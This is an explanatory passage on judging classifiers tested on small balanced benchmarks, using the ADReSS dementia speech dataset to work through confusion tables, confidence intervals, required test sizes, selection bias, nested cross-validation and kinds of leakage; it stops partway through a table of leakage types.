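# Judging classifiers tested on small, balanced benchmarks: generalisation and robustness to changed inputs in high-stakes assessment

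## What a benchmark score says, and the dementia example used throughout

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a few categories. Spam filters are a familiar example, and the same technique can sort transcripts of patients' speech into "dementia" and "healthy". Researchers usually judge a classifier on a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases with known answers, and report the share it got right. Medical benchmarks tend to be small because people with both a firm diagnosis and a usable recording are hard to find. Their makers often balance them too, including as many healthy people as ill ones.

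A classifier that scores 83% on a small, balanced benchmark may not have an 83% chance of being right about the next patient. This matters most in high-stakes assessment, where an error can alter someone's care, liberty, schooling or job. In medical screening, for example, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* that misleading explanations from a model can contribute to misdiagnosis and delay treatment.

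### The ADReSS dataset

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, affects how people speak, and one public dataset has let many research groups test their classifiers on the same speakers. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, released it for a competition under the name ADReSS. The recordings come from DementiaBank, an archive of speech by people with and without dementia. Each speaker describes the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing from a standard language test in which a boy on a stool reaches for biscuits while the sink in front of his mother overflows. Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond surface form*, trace the recordings to a University of Pittsburgh programme that collected them between 1983 and 1988. They report that descriptions average 90 words for patients and 105 for healthy speakers, so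 a classifier has about one paragraph of speech per person.

ADReSS holds 156 people, 78 with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without. The organisers assigned 108 to training and 48 to testing.

| | With Alzheimer's disease | Without | Mean MMSE, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 54 (24 men, 30 women) | 54 (24 men, 30 women) | 17.0 / 29.1 |
| Test | 24 (11 men, 13 women) | 24 (11 men, 13 women) | 19.5 / 28.8 |

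(The MMSE, or Mini-Mental State Examination, is a short test of memory and orientation with a maximum of 30 points.)

The two groups match by gender and five-year age band. For instance, the table on DementiaBank's *ADReSS 2020 Challenge* page lists nine women aged 60 to 64 with the disease and nine without it.

Luz and colleagues wanted results that other groups could compare. Earlier studies had used different parts of DementiaBank, with different proportions of patients. *To BERT or Not To BERT* (Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues, 2020) counts 322 entries for patients and 229 for healthy people in the parent collection. *Acoustic and Language Based Deep Learning Approaches for Alzheimer's Dementia Detection* (Mahajan and Baths, 2021) reports that the subset used for one 2019 neural network held 1,049 transcripts from patients and 243 from healthy speakers. A program that always answered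 "dementia" would score 58% on the first and 81% on the second. On ADReSS, where the two classes are the same size, it would score 50%, so always guessing one class gives no advantage.

Matching also reduces confounding, where a classifier relies on some other difference between the groups instead of signs of the disease. *Crossing the “Cookie Theft” Corpus Chasm* (2021) points out that patients and healthy speakers in the parent collection differed significantly in age and education, so a classifier could improve its score there by telling older speakers from younger ones. ADReSS largely removes this problem for age and gender, but not for education, because a larger share of the healthy group had studied beyond high school. *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023), which describes the organisers' successor dataset, lists educational level among the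 imbalances to correct. The organisers did not match on severity, which would hardly have been possible, and the MMSE averages show that the benchmark mostly compares clear impairment with good health.

The organisers also filtered out steady background noise and evened the volume, because recording quality varied. They kept only one session per person. Many people appear several times in the parent collection, so a classifier could otherwise be trained on recordings of a speaker and then recognise the same speaker in the test.

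Results from Mahajan and Baths give some idea of how these choices affected accuracy. They rebuilt two neural networks whose designers had reported accuracies of 83.8% and 88.2% on DementiaBank. The rebuilt versions reached 68.8% and 72.9% on the ADReSS test set. Mahajan and Baths attribute the drop mainly to repeated speakers in DementiaBank. That is plausible, but ADReSS also has only about an eighth as many transcripts, and networks of this kind need a lot of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated speakers. The 88.2% was also less impressive than it looked if patients made up 81% of the test data, as they did of the whole subset, because labelling everyone a patient would then have been 81% accurate.

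### Training, validation and test sets

Training adjusts a classifier to fit labelled cases, so a fair test needs cases that were not used in training. The danger is overfitting, in which the model fits peculiarities of the available data that do not recur in new data. The standard remedy is to split the data into parts and use each for a different purpose.

Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, divided 237 DementiaBank speakers into three sets. The models learned from 116 speakers, the training set. The researchers used another 50, the validation set, to compare settings such as the length of training or the number of worked examples in a prompt. They then ran only the best settings from that comparison on the remaining 71, the test set.

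Setting aside 50 of the 108 ADReSS training cases for validation would leave only 58 for training, so many groups use cross-validation instead. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the training data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, repeats this until every part has been used for testing, and averages the ten results. A stratified version keeps the ratio of ill to healthy people the same in every part. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, each part is a single person, so ADReSS requires 108 rounds of training.

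Cross-validation results depend more than one might expect on how the data are split. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a support vector machine (a conventional classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of cases) on ten numerical features of each description. It scored 79.6% in ten-fold cross-validation, 87.0% with one person left out at a time, and 81.3% on the 48 test cases. They suggest that the leave-one-out score was higher than the ten-fold score because the training sets were larger, but ten more transcripts seem too few to explain a difference of seven percentage points.

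The test set is a firmer check because the organisers withheld its labels during the competition. Each team submitted predictions from up to five models per task and received the scores.

### Three ways to turn a language model into a classifier

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words that its trainers had masked. This taught it how words generally go together, which is why it can do well on a new task with few labelled examples. Researchers can use such a model on transcripts in three ways.

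Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled cases, which changes the model's own parameters. For BERT, the researcher adds a classification layer that converts the model's numerical summary of the transcript into a choice between two classes, then trains the model and the layer together on the 108 training transcripts. With larger models, researchers commonly train only a small set of added parameters. Some researchers skip the extra layer and train the model to produce a label word such as "Healthy".

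A frozen model's parameters stay fixed. The researcher runs each transcript through the model to get a list of numbers (an embedding), then trains a small separate classifier on the embeddings. Haulcy and Glass (2021), in *Classifying Alzheimer's Disease Using Audio and Text-Based Representations of Speech*, did this on ADReSS with BERT embeddings and several conventional classifiers.

Prompting involves no training. The user gives the model a transcript with an instruction and takes its answer as the classification. Zero-shot prompting uses no worked examples, while few-shot prompting adds some to the instruction. Sweidan, El-Yacoubi and Semmar (2025), in *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection*, tried up to 20 examples per class on ADReSS and reached 82% accuracy. Few-shot prompting still requires labelled cases, and someone has to choose how many to show and which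 ones.

The way a model is used can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes both sound and text, on ADReSS in three ways. Zero-shot prompting gave 52.1% accuracy, which is about chance. The frozen model with a small classifier on top reached 87.5%, and fine-tuned versions ranged from 79.0% to 87.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes information relevant to dementia even where its direct answers are unreliable. A claim that "a language model detects dementia" therefore applies to a model used in a particular way, not to the model alone.

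### The confusion table of a fine-tuned BERT model

BERT is old by the standards of the field, but it is still competitive on this dataset. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a combination of BERT and the speech model Whisper separated patients from healthy people slightly better than their own new method, though its accuracy was somewhat lower. BERT is also the model whose behaviour on ADReSS is best documented, because Novikova (2021) fine-tuned it on the 108 training transcripts to study how it responds to altered text, in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text*. Its results on the 48 unaltered test transcripts were as follows.

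| | Classifier answers "dementia" | Classifier answers "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has Alzheimer's disease | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Healthy | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 22 | 26 | 48 |

These counts are a reconstruction. Novikova published rates to two decimals, and with 24 people in each group only one set of whole numbers fits them. All the usual measures follow from the four inner cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right: 40/48, or 83%.
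- Sensitivity is the share of ill people it correctly flags: 19/24, or 79%. Machine-learning papers call this recall.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears: 21/24, or 88%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are in fact ill: 19/22, or 86%. Doctors call it the positive predictive value, and the figure of 86% holds only where half the people tested are ill.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.83 here.

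Accuracy counts every error equally, but these errors would have affected people differently. Five patients would have gone home with a false all-clear, and three healthy people would have been told that they might have dementia. F1 leaves out the 21 people who were correctly cleared, but it is low when a classifier finds hardly any patients. When Taherinezhad and colleagues trained MedAlpaca, a medical language model, to produce a label word, its F1 for impaired speakers was 0.06. With a classification layer, the same model reached 0.82.

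The last common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), requires a score for each person, not just a yes or no. Most classifiers produce such a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the answer is "dementia". A lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random ill person receives a higher score than a random healthy one. The ADReSS test set contains 24 × 24 = 576 such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and the zero-shot model in the comparison by Wang and colleagues had 0.476. A prompted model that returns only a label doesn't provide the ranking needed to compute an AUC. Sweidan and colleagues therefore attached to each worked example a probability derived from the speaker's MMSE score, so that the model would also answer with a probability. Their AUC was 0.86.

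How a paper calculated its AUC is worth checking. *Comparing Pre-trained and Feature-Based Models for Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease* (Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC for BERT that equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Calculating the AUC from yes-or-no answers gives exactly this value, and that is probably what happened. An AUC calculated this way describes a single threshold, so it should not be compared with the others.

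The total of 40 correct answers is more stable than its division between the two groups. In their 2020 paper, Balagopalan and colleagues, who worked at the same company as Novikova, also report 83.3% for a fine-tuned BERT model, but with 21 of 24 patients and 19 of 24 healthy people correct, the reverse of the split in the table above. The difference may come from a separate training run, or one of the papers may have swapped the two classes when calculating the rates. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. In the 2021 paper, they average over three runs that differ only in their random starting point. Sensitivity and specificity are both 83%, with accuracies between about 81% and 85%. The table is therefore not grounds for concluding that BERT is better at clearing healthy people than at finding patients.

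Other ADReSS scores can also be converted into numbers of people, since each of the 48 people in the test set accounts for 2.1 percentage points. The organisers' baseline classifiers got 30 right from the sound of the voice and 36 from features of the hand-made transcripts. The support vector machine with ten features got 39, one fewer than BERT. The review *Deep learning-based speech analysis for Alzheimer's disease detection* puts the best competition entries at about 90%, which is 43 people.

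### Why 40 of 48 may not carry over

A classifier with this score may do worse in use for four reasons. The first is chance, because 48 people is a small sample and another 48 from the same source could have produced a noticeably different count. The second is selection. Researchers try many models and settings and tend to publish the ones that did well, which pushes the published figure above what the same classifier would achieve on fresh cases. Third, the classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease, as level of schooling might. Fourth, the population or the input may change. Far fewer than half of the people in a real clinic may have the disease, and their words may reach the classifier through a different task, microphone or transcription method.

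## How wide the margin of error is on a small test set

The fine-tuned BERT model's true accuracy is the share of people it would classify correctly if it were run on everyone who could have ended up in the ADReSS test set, all recorded and transcribed in the same way. Nobody can run that test, so we estimate the true accuracy from the model's 40 correct answers out of 48. The margin of error describes how far that estimate is likely to be from the true accuracy.

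Papers often leave out the margin of error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers, 16% of which reported any statistics. In psychology, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched for articles that reported language models' performance and found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty.

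### The standard error of an accuracy

Score each test case 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is p, these scores average p, and their variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p). Variances of independent cases add up, so the number of correct answers among n cases has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into an accuracy and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one:

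SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so the textbook method substitutes the measured accuracy. For 40 of 48, this gives a standard error of √(0.833 × 0.167/48) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. When n is large, measured accuracies follow a bell-shaped normal curve around the true one, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simple normal interval, or Wald interval, is therefore 83.3% ± 10.5 percentage points, or 73% to 94%. The "95%" describes the method. If many researchers each drew a fresh test set and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy.

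Confidence intervals based on the normal curve contain the true accuracy less often when the test set is small. One reason is that the normal curve is symmetrical, while a good classifier's scores bunch up near the top and trail off below because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Another is that the standard error is calculated from the observed score, so a lucky score close to 100% also produces a narrow interval.

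A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would flag all 24 ADReSS patients 29% of the time (0.95 to the power of 24). Each time, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true value. The interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, but here it would miss at least 29% of the time.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated results for models whose true accuracy they knew. At 100 cases, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and high true performance, intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time in many instances, and 60% of the time or less in some.

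### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval still uses the normal curve but doesn't calculate the standard error from the measured score. It takes each possible true accuracy p, works out the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The two limits are the values at which

(measured accuracy − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96.

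This is a quadratic equation in p. For k correct answers out of n, its solutions are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

With k = 40 and n = 48, this comes to (41.92 ± 5.41)/51.84, or 70.4% to 91.3%. Each end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors from the score of 83.3%, using the standard error that would apply if that end were the true accuracy: 6.6 points at 70.4% and 4.1 points at 91.3%. Because the standard error is larger at the lower end, the interval extends further below the score than above it. Anglin explains the midpoint more intuitively, as the score one would get after adding about four imaginary cases, half of them right and half wrong.

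The same formula gives intervals for sensitivity and specificity, but n is then the number of people in that group.

| | Correct | Score | Simple normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 of 48 | 83% | 73% to 94% | 70% to 91% |
| Sensitivity | 19 of 24 | 79% | 63% to 95% | 60% to 91% |
| Specificity | 21 of 24 | 88% | 74% to 101% | 69% to 96% |

The classifier is clearly better than guessing, since the lower limit for its accuracy is far above 50%, but it is hard to say how much better. 24 patients are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 91% from one of 60%. A clinic might well accept a classifier that misses about one patient in eleven, as it would at 91%, but refuse one that misses four in ten, as it would at 60%.

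These intervals cover chance in who was tested and nothing else. They apply to further people chosen and recorded as the ADReSS speakers were.

### Which interval to use

Recent guidance on testing language models differs on how to calculate the margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple normal approach, with the standard error in brackets under each score. He is mostly considering tests with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that many newer tests have only tens or hundreds, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, updates those probabilities using the test results, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. Unlike a confidence interval, this range can be read as having a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy.

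Two further methods are common. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two correct and two incorrect answers to the data and then applies the simple formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, at the price of some extra width. This is what each method gives for the ADReSS accuracy and for a perfect score on 24 patients:

| Method | 40 of 48 | 24 of 24 |
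|---|---|---|
| Simple normal | 72.8% to 93.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70.4% to 91.3% | 86.2% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 70.1% to 91.5% | 83.3% to 102.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 69.8% to 92.5% | 85.8% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform start | 70.3% to 91.2% | 86.3% to 99.9% |

For a score of 40 out of 48, the methods differ by at most three percentage points, which is small compared with the interval's width of about 21 points. Reporting an interval from any of them would be much better than reporting none. For a perfect or nearly perfect score, the choice of method matters a lot, and the simple interval is useless.

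Arawjo also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores, after simulations with 15 to 100 cases, and his software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15. He strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 cases. The bootstrap draws new test sets at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Resampling 24 correct answers can only produce 24 correct answers, so the bootstrap wrongly gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, as the simple formula does. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Anglin leans towards Agresti–Coull because it is simple, and finds Wilson and Clopper–Pearson about as good. The main disagreement is over how to compare two models on the same cases, where Arawjo's simulations favour an older formula over the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

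F1 isn't a share of cases, so its margin of error needs a separate method. Anglin adds one imaginary case to each of the four cells of the confusion table before bootstrapping. Bowyer and colleagues also add one to each cell, but then draw thousands of plausible tables from the corresponding probability distribution and calculate F1 for each.

### How many test cases a given precision takes

Turning the standard error formula around gives the number of cases needed for a margin of plus or minus m:

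n = z² × p(1 − p)/m²

A margin of plus or minus 5 points at an accuracy of 83.3% requires 3.84 × 0.139/0.0025 = 213.4, or 214 test cases. This falls between the figures in Anglin's table of required sizes, which is based on the Agresti–Coull interval and lists 245 cases at 80% accuracy and 199 at 85%. ADReSS has 156 people, including the training set.

Precision gets expensive quickly, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Plus or minus 2.5 points would need 854.

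These figures are for accuracy. For sensitivity, only ill people count towards n. At a sensitivity of 79%, a margin of 5 points requires 254 ill people, so a balanced test set would need 508 people. If only a quarter of the people tested are ill, the total rises to 1,016.

Telling two classifiers apart can take an even larger test set. In Miller's example, two models with moderately correlated scores differ by three points, and detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. Many published rankings on ADReSS depend on differences of one or two people.

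### Repeated small samples of brain scans

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of sample size on real medical data. Several small studies that tried to recognise depression from brain scans had reported accuracies of 80% or more. But when about 170 people in 49 teams competed on a collection of 2,240 scans, they reached only 60% to 65% on a large independent test set. This was puzzling, because more data should have improved accuracy.

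Flint and colleagues took this collection and dropped patients at random until 934 people with depression and 934 healthy people remained. A linear support vector machine had an accuracy of about 61% on these 1,868 people. To simulate many separate research groups with small samples, they then drew 1,000 balanced samples for every sample size from 4 to 150 and recorded how the accuracies varied.

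They did this in three experiments. In the first, they trained and tested on the same few people, using leave-one-out cross-validation. In the second, only the training set was small, and they tested each model on 300 people. In the third, they trained a single model on 1,254 people and varied only the size of the test set. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

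| What was small | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10% to 95% (15 points) | 35% to 81% (6 points) |
| Only the training set | 32% to 69% (7.1 points) | 51% to 70% (3.0 points) |
| Only the test set | 35% to 95% (10 points) | 51% to 79% (4 points) |

A classifier with a true accuracy near 61% could score 95% on a test sample of 20, even after ample training. With a small training set and a large test set, no model got above 70%.

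Too few training cases can produce a poor classifier, which a large test set will reveal, but too few test cases produce a poor measurement however good the classifier is. For the third experiment, the standard error formula predicts a spread of 10.9 points with 20 test cases and 4.9 points with 100. The observed spread was slightly smaller, as expected when all the small test sets come from the same pool of 300 people.

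The formula is less accurate for the first experiment. It would give about 11 points for 20 people, but the observed figure was 15. In cross-validation the models change along with the people, and their training sets overlap, so the errors aren't independent. A Wilson interval around a cross-validated score is therefore likely to be too narrow.

To check that the spread in scores was not specific to brain scans, Flint and colleagues repeated the procedure with a dummy classifier. It ignored the scans and guessed according to the proportion of patients in the training data, so its true accuracy was exactly 50%. Its scores spread out in the same way in small samples, as did those of 48 other combinations of classifier and data preparation.

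They report that 13% of the test sets of 100 people gave an accuracy of 70% or more, but with a mean of 61% and a standard deviation of 4 points, only one or two per cent should have. The observed range is centred on 65%, so the pool of 300 was probably a few points easier than average, which would itself be sampling error. The support vector machine stopped improving after about 30 training cases, presumably because it could only learn a simple rule from these scans. But a model that can learn more from 108 transcripts than from 30 would lose accuracy with a smaller training set.

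A score from a test set chosen in advance is about as likely to be too low as too high. Among the test sets of 20, some gave scores of 35% and others 95%. Chance alone is therefore no reason to adjust the 83% downward. Scores are biased upward only when people pick the better ones out of many, as happens in tuning and publication.

### Several recordings of one person

All the formulas so far assume independent cases. Two recordings of the same person are not independent, because if the person's way of speaking leads a classifier to get one wrong, it will probably get the other wrong too. ADReSS avoids this problem by including only one recording per person, but many other speech datasets have several.

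The design effect is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance. With B recordings per person it is about

1 + (B − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between people. Dividing the number of recordings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which takes the place of n in the Wilson formula. Suppose a test set had three recordings of each of 48 people, 144 in all, and ρ were 0.5. The design effect would be 2 and the effective sample 72. At an accuracy of 83%, the simple margin would then be 8.6 points, where treating all 144 recordings as independent would give 6.1.

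Grouping can increase the error much more than this. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on school maths problems that included many variants of the same templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between repeated draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Under the formula, with ρ at about 0.74, those 100 problems provide only as much information as 13 independent ones. Miller found standard errors as small as a third of the correct size on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

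The usual remedy is to estimate ρ from the test results, or to bootstrap whole people instead of single recordings. Both work badly with few people. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. Anglin gets closer to 95% by using the t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution, to shrink the effective sample further when there are few people. Qiu prefers to take ρ from earlier results on similar data. A test set with 200 recordings of ten people doesn't contain enough information about differences between people, and more recordings of the same ten people won't add it.

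### Different splits, seeds and runs

A classifier's score also depends on which cases go into the test set. In *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024) studied this with mammograms of 700 women who had an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer. The task was to predict which of them would be found at surgery to have invasive cancer. The researchers shuffled the cases dozens of times, each time using 400 for training and 300 for testing. For one type of model, the test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across shuffles, and the ranking of competing models changed too. Only 49 of the 300 women in the test set had invasive cancer.

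Splits that gave a higher AUC in cross-validation on the training cases tended to give a lower one on the test cases. This is expected, because easy cases in one set are missing from the other. ADReSS has a fixed split, which stops researchers from choosing a favourable one, but its results still come from a single split.

Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because the new classification layer starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives a slightly different classifier. The three BERT runs that Balagopalan and colleagues averaged differed by about two correct answers at most. Papers often print this spread after the score with a plus-or-minus sign, and readers can easily mistake it for the margin of error. But all three runs used the same 48 people, so their spread doesn't show how the classifier would do on 48 others. The Wilson interval treats the classifier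 as fixed and ignores the variation between seeds, so a paper should report both the interval and the spread.

A prompted language model can change its answer to the same case without retraining, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which cases are in the test and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers to each case. Asking K times per case and averaging divides the second part by K but leaves the first unchanged. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across cases, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On 48 cases, a two-thirds cut would reduce the margin of error from about 14 points to about 8.

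Like repeated recordings, repeated answers must not count as extra cases. Ten answers about each of 48 people are still evidence about only 48 people. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where language models played the same games many times, intervals that accounted for the shared prompts were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

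Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word, makes its answers less random, but Miller advises against doing this just to steady the score. At the lowest setting, a 60% chance of answering a case correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In his example of a true-or-false test, this triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of cases, which repeated answers cannot reduce. If the model answers with a single label, he recommends averaging the probability it assigns to the correct label across the cases.

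## How tuning, leakage and publication push the score up

Picking the highest of several scores turns chance errors into an upward bias. The top-scoring system is usually fairly good, but its score also reflects luck with those particular test cases, and that luck won't carry over to new cases.

### The best of twenty systems

Suppose twenty classifiers all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and their designers test each one on 48 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/48), or 5.8 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score should be about 80 + 1.87 × 5.8 = 91%. The normal curve gives a slight overestimate here. Exact binomial probabilities give an average best score of 43.2 correct answers, or 90%, which is ten points above the top system's true accuracy even though nobody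 made a mistake.

| Systems compared, all with a true accuracy of 80% | Expected best score on 48 cases | Expected best score on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| 100 | 93.1% | 83.1% |

The best entries in the ADReSS competition classified about 43 of the 48 people correctly. If twenty independent systems each had a true accuracy of 80%, at least one would score that high 72% of the time. The winning entries' true accuracy may well have been above 80%, but their scores are weak evidence of it. A team that reported only the best of its five permitted entries would gain up to six percentage points if all five were equally good.

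These figures assume that the systems' errors are independent, but errors are correlated when everyone tests on the same people. Some descriptions are hard for every classifier, and many classifiers start from the same language model. If r is the correlation between the scores of any two systems, the winner's expected advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the 10.8 points from the normal curve become 7.6, and at 0.8 they become 4.8. But if the 48 people happen to be easy to classify, every score is too high, and comparing the systems won't reveal it.

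Inflation is also smaller when one system really is much better than the rest, because it would probably have won without luck. On ADReSS, the gaps between systems are so small that much of the ranking depends on luck.

The fine-tuned BERT model's 83% is less exposed to this problem than the top scores. BERT was a standard choice, Novikova wanted to study how it responded to altered text rather than win a competition, and Balagopalan and colleagues got about the same accuracy in their own runs. A reader should therefore discount a 90% from the top of a ranking more than an 83% from the middle.

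### Choosing features and settings on the test cases

The same thing happens within a single study when a researcher chooses among features. A feature is a measured property of the input, such as the share of pronouns or the average length of a pause, and software can calculate hundreds of them for each description. Suppose a researcher tests 50 features that have nothing to do with dementia on 54 patients and 54 healthy people. For each feature, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(1/54 + 1/54), or 0.19 standard deviations. The largest of the 50 differences will be around 0.48 standard deviations, enough to make that feature look moderately useful.

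A researcher who picks that feature using all 108 people and then runs a cross-validation will get a score above chance. In each round the classifier trains without the people in the test part, but their data already helped to make the feature look good. If the researcher picked the feature using only the training part, the difference would usually vanish in the test part.

Tuning can cause the same problem. Most classifiers have settings that the researcher must choose, usually by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best cross-validated score. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but a paper that reports the best score as the classifier's accuracy overstates the accuracy, because that score was picked from many. Choosing among prompts for a language model is also tuning if the researcher compares them on the cases used to calculate the published score.

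Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much these habits matter. They gave imaginary people 50 features made of random numbers and assigned half of them to each class. The features could not predict the class, so a sound test had to average 50% accuracy. They compared five ways of validating a classifier on samples of 20 to 1,000 people, repeating each test 50 times. They ran every test with both a complex method based on a support vector machine and a simpler one, logistic regression.

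| Validation scheme | Features chosen on | Settings tuned on | Accuracy on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split into training and test sets | Training data | Training data | About 50% at all sample sizes |
| Nested cross-validation | Training data | Training data | About 50% at all sample sizes |
| Partly nested, tuning only | All data | Training data | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
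| Partly nested, feature selection only | Training data | All data | Significantly above 50% at 56% of sample sizes (support vector machine) or 2% (logistic regression) |
| "K-fold" cross-validation | All data | All data | Well above 50%, most of all in small samples, and still visible at 1,000 people |

The name of the last scheme is a little misleading, because its upward bias comes from choosing features and settings on all the data before cross-validating. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation has no such bias when the classifier's features and settings are fixed before the data are seen.

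Vabalas and colleagues tested a classifier on two of ten random data points, each with two features. It got 81% of the test points right on average over 1,000 repeats when they developed it on all ten points, and 50% when they kept the two test points out. This gap of 31 percentage points is closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because ten data points is an extreme case and developing a classifier on the test points is a cruder error than choosing features on all the data.

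Having more features to choose from increased the bias. Trying more combinations of settings also increased it, but only for the support vector machine. When the researchers put a real difference between the classes into ten of the 50 features, the gap between the biased and unbiased schemes narrowed but did not close. Scores from the unbiased schemes rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with about 700 people. The biased scheme often gave a score of 100% in samples smaller than 60.

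Feature selection inflated scores more than tuning did here, but this may not hold for a fine-tuned language model. Such a model usually has no separate feature selection step, and Vabalas and colleagues expect tuning to matter more without one. Choosing the length of training, the learning rate, the random seed or the wording of any prompt could inflate the model's score.

### How nested cross-validation works

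Nested cross-validation repeats every choice inside each round, using only that round's training data. On the 108 ADReSS training cases it would go like this:

1. Divide the people into ten outer parts of ten or eleven each, and set one part aside.
2. Run a separate, inner cross-validation on the remaining 97 or 98 people to choose the features and settings.
3. Train a classifier with those choices on all 97 or 98, and test it once on the people set aside.
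4. Repeat the whole process for each of the other nine parts, making the choices afresh every time, and average the ten scores.

The ten rounds may produce classifiers with different features and settings, so the average score measures the procedure for building classifiers rather than any single classifier. To get a classifier for use, the researcher runs the procedure once more on everyone's data.

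The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the amount of computing. Vabalas and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings for their support vector machine. With ten inner parts, that takes 490 training runs in each outer round and 4,900 in total, which is easy for a support vector machine but a lot for a fine-tuned language model. Fixing the settings in advance, or taking them from earlier work on other data, avoids bias from tuning without extra training runs. A single untouched test set also gives an unbiased score, but the score varies more because fewer people are tested.

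Nesting also covers only the choices automated inside the loop. If a researcher gets 78% from a correct nested cross-validation, changes the model, runs it again, gets 82% and publishes that, the published score is again affected by selection. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, make this point about small datasets generally, and add that it applies when researchers rely on what earlier groups found to work on the same data. The later group's score may then benefit from the earlier group's luck, even if the later group follows every rule.

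### The kinds of leakage

Choosing features using all the data is one form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model or its designers before the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight forms. The examples in the right-hand column show how each could arise in work on dementia and speech.

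| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team reports accuracy on the transcripts that it used for training |
| Pre-processing on all the data | A team copies transcripts to enlarge the smaller class and splits the data afterwards, so that copies land on both sides |
| Feature selection on all the data | A team picks the ten most telling features before cross-validation |
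| Duplicates | A team trains on the parent collection and tests on ADReSS, which reuses some of its recordings |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include a prescription for a dementia drug |
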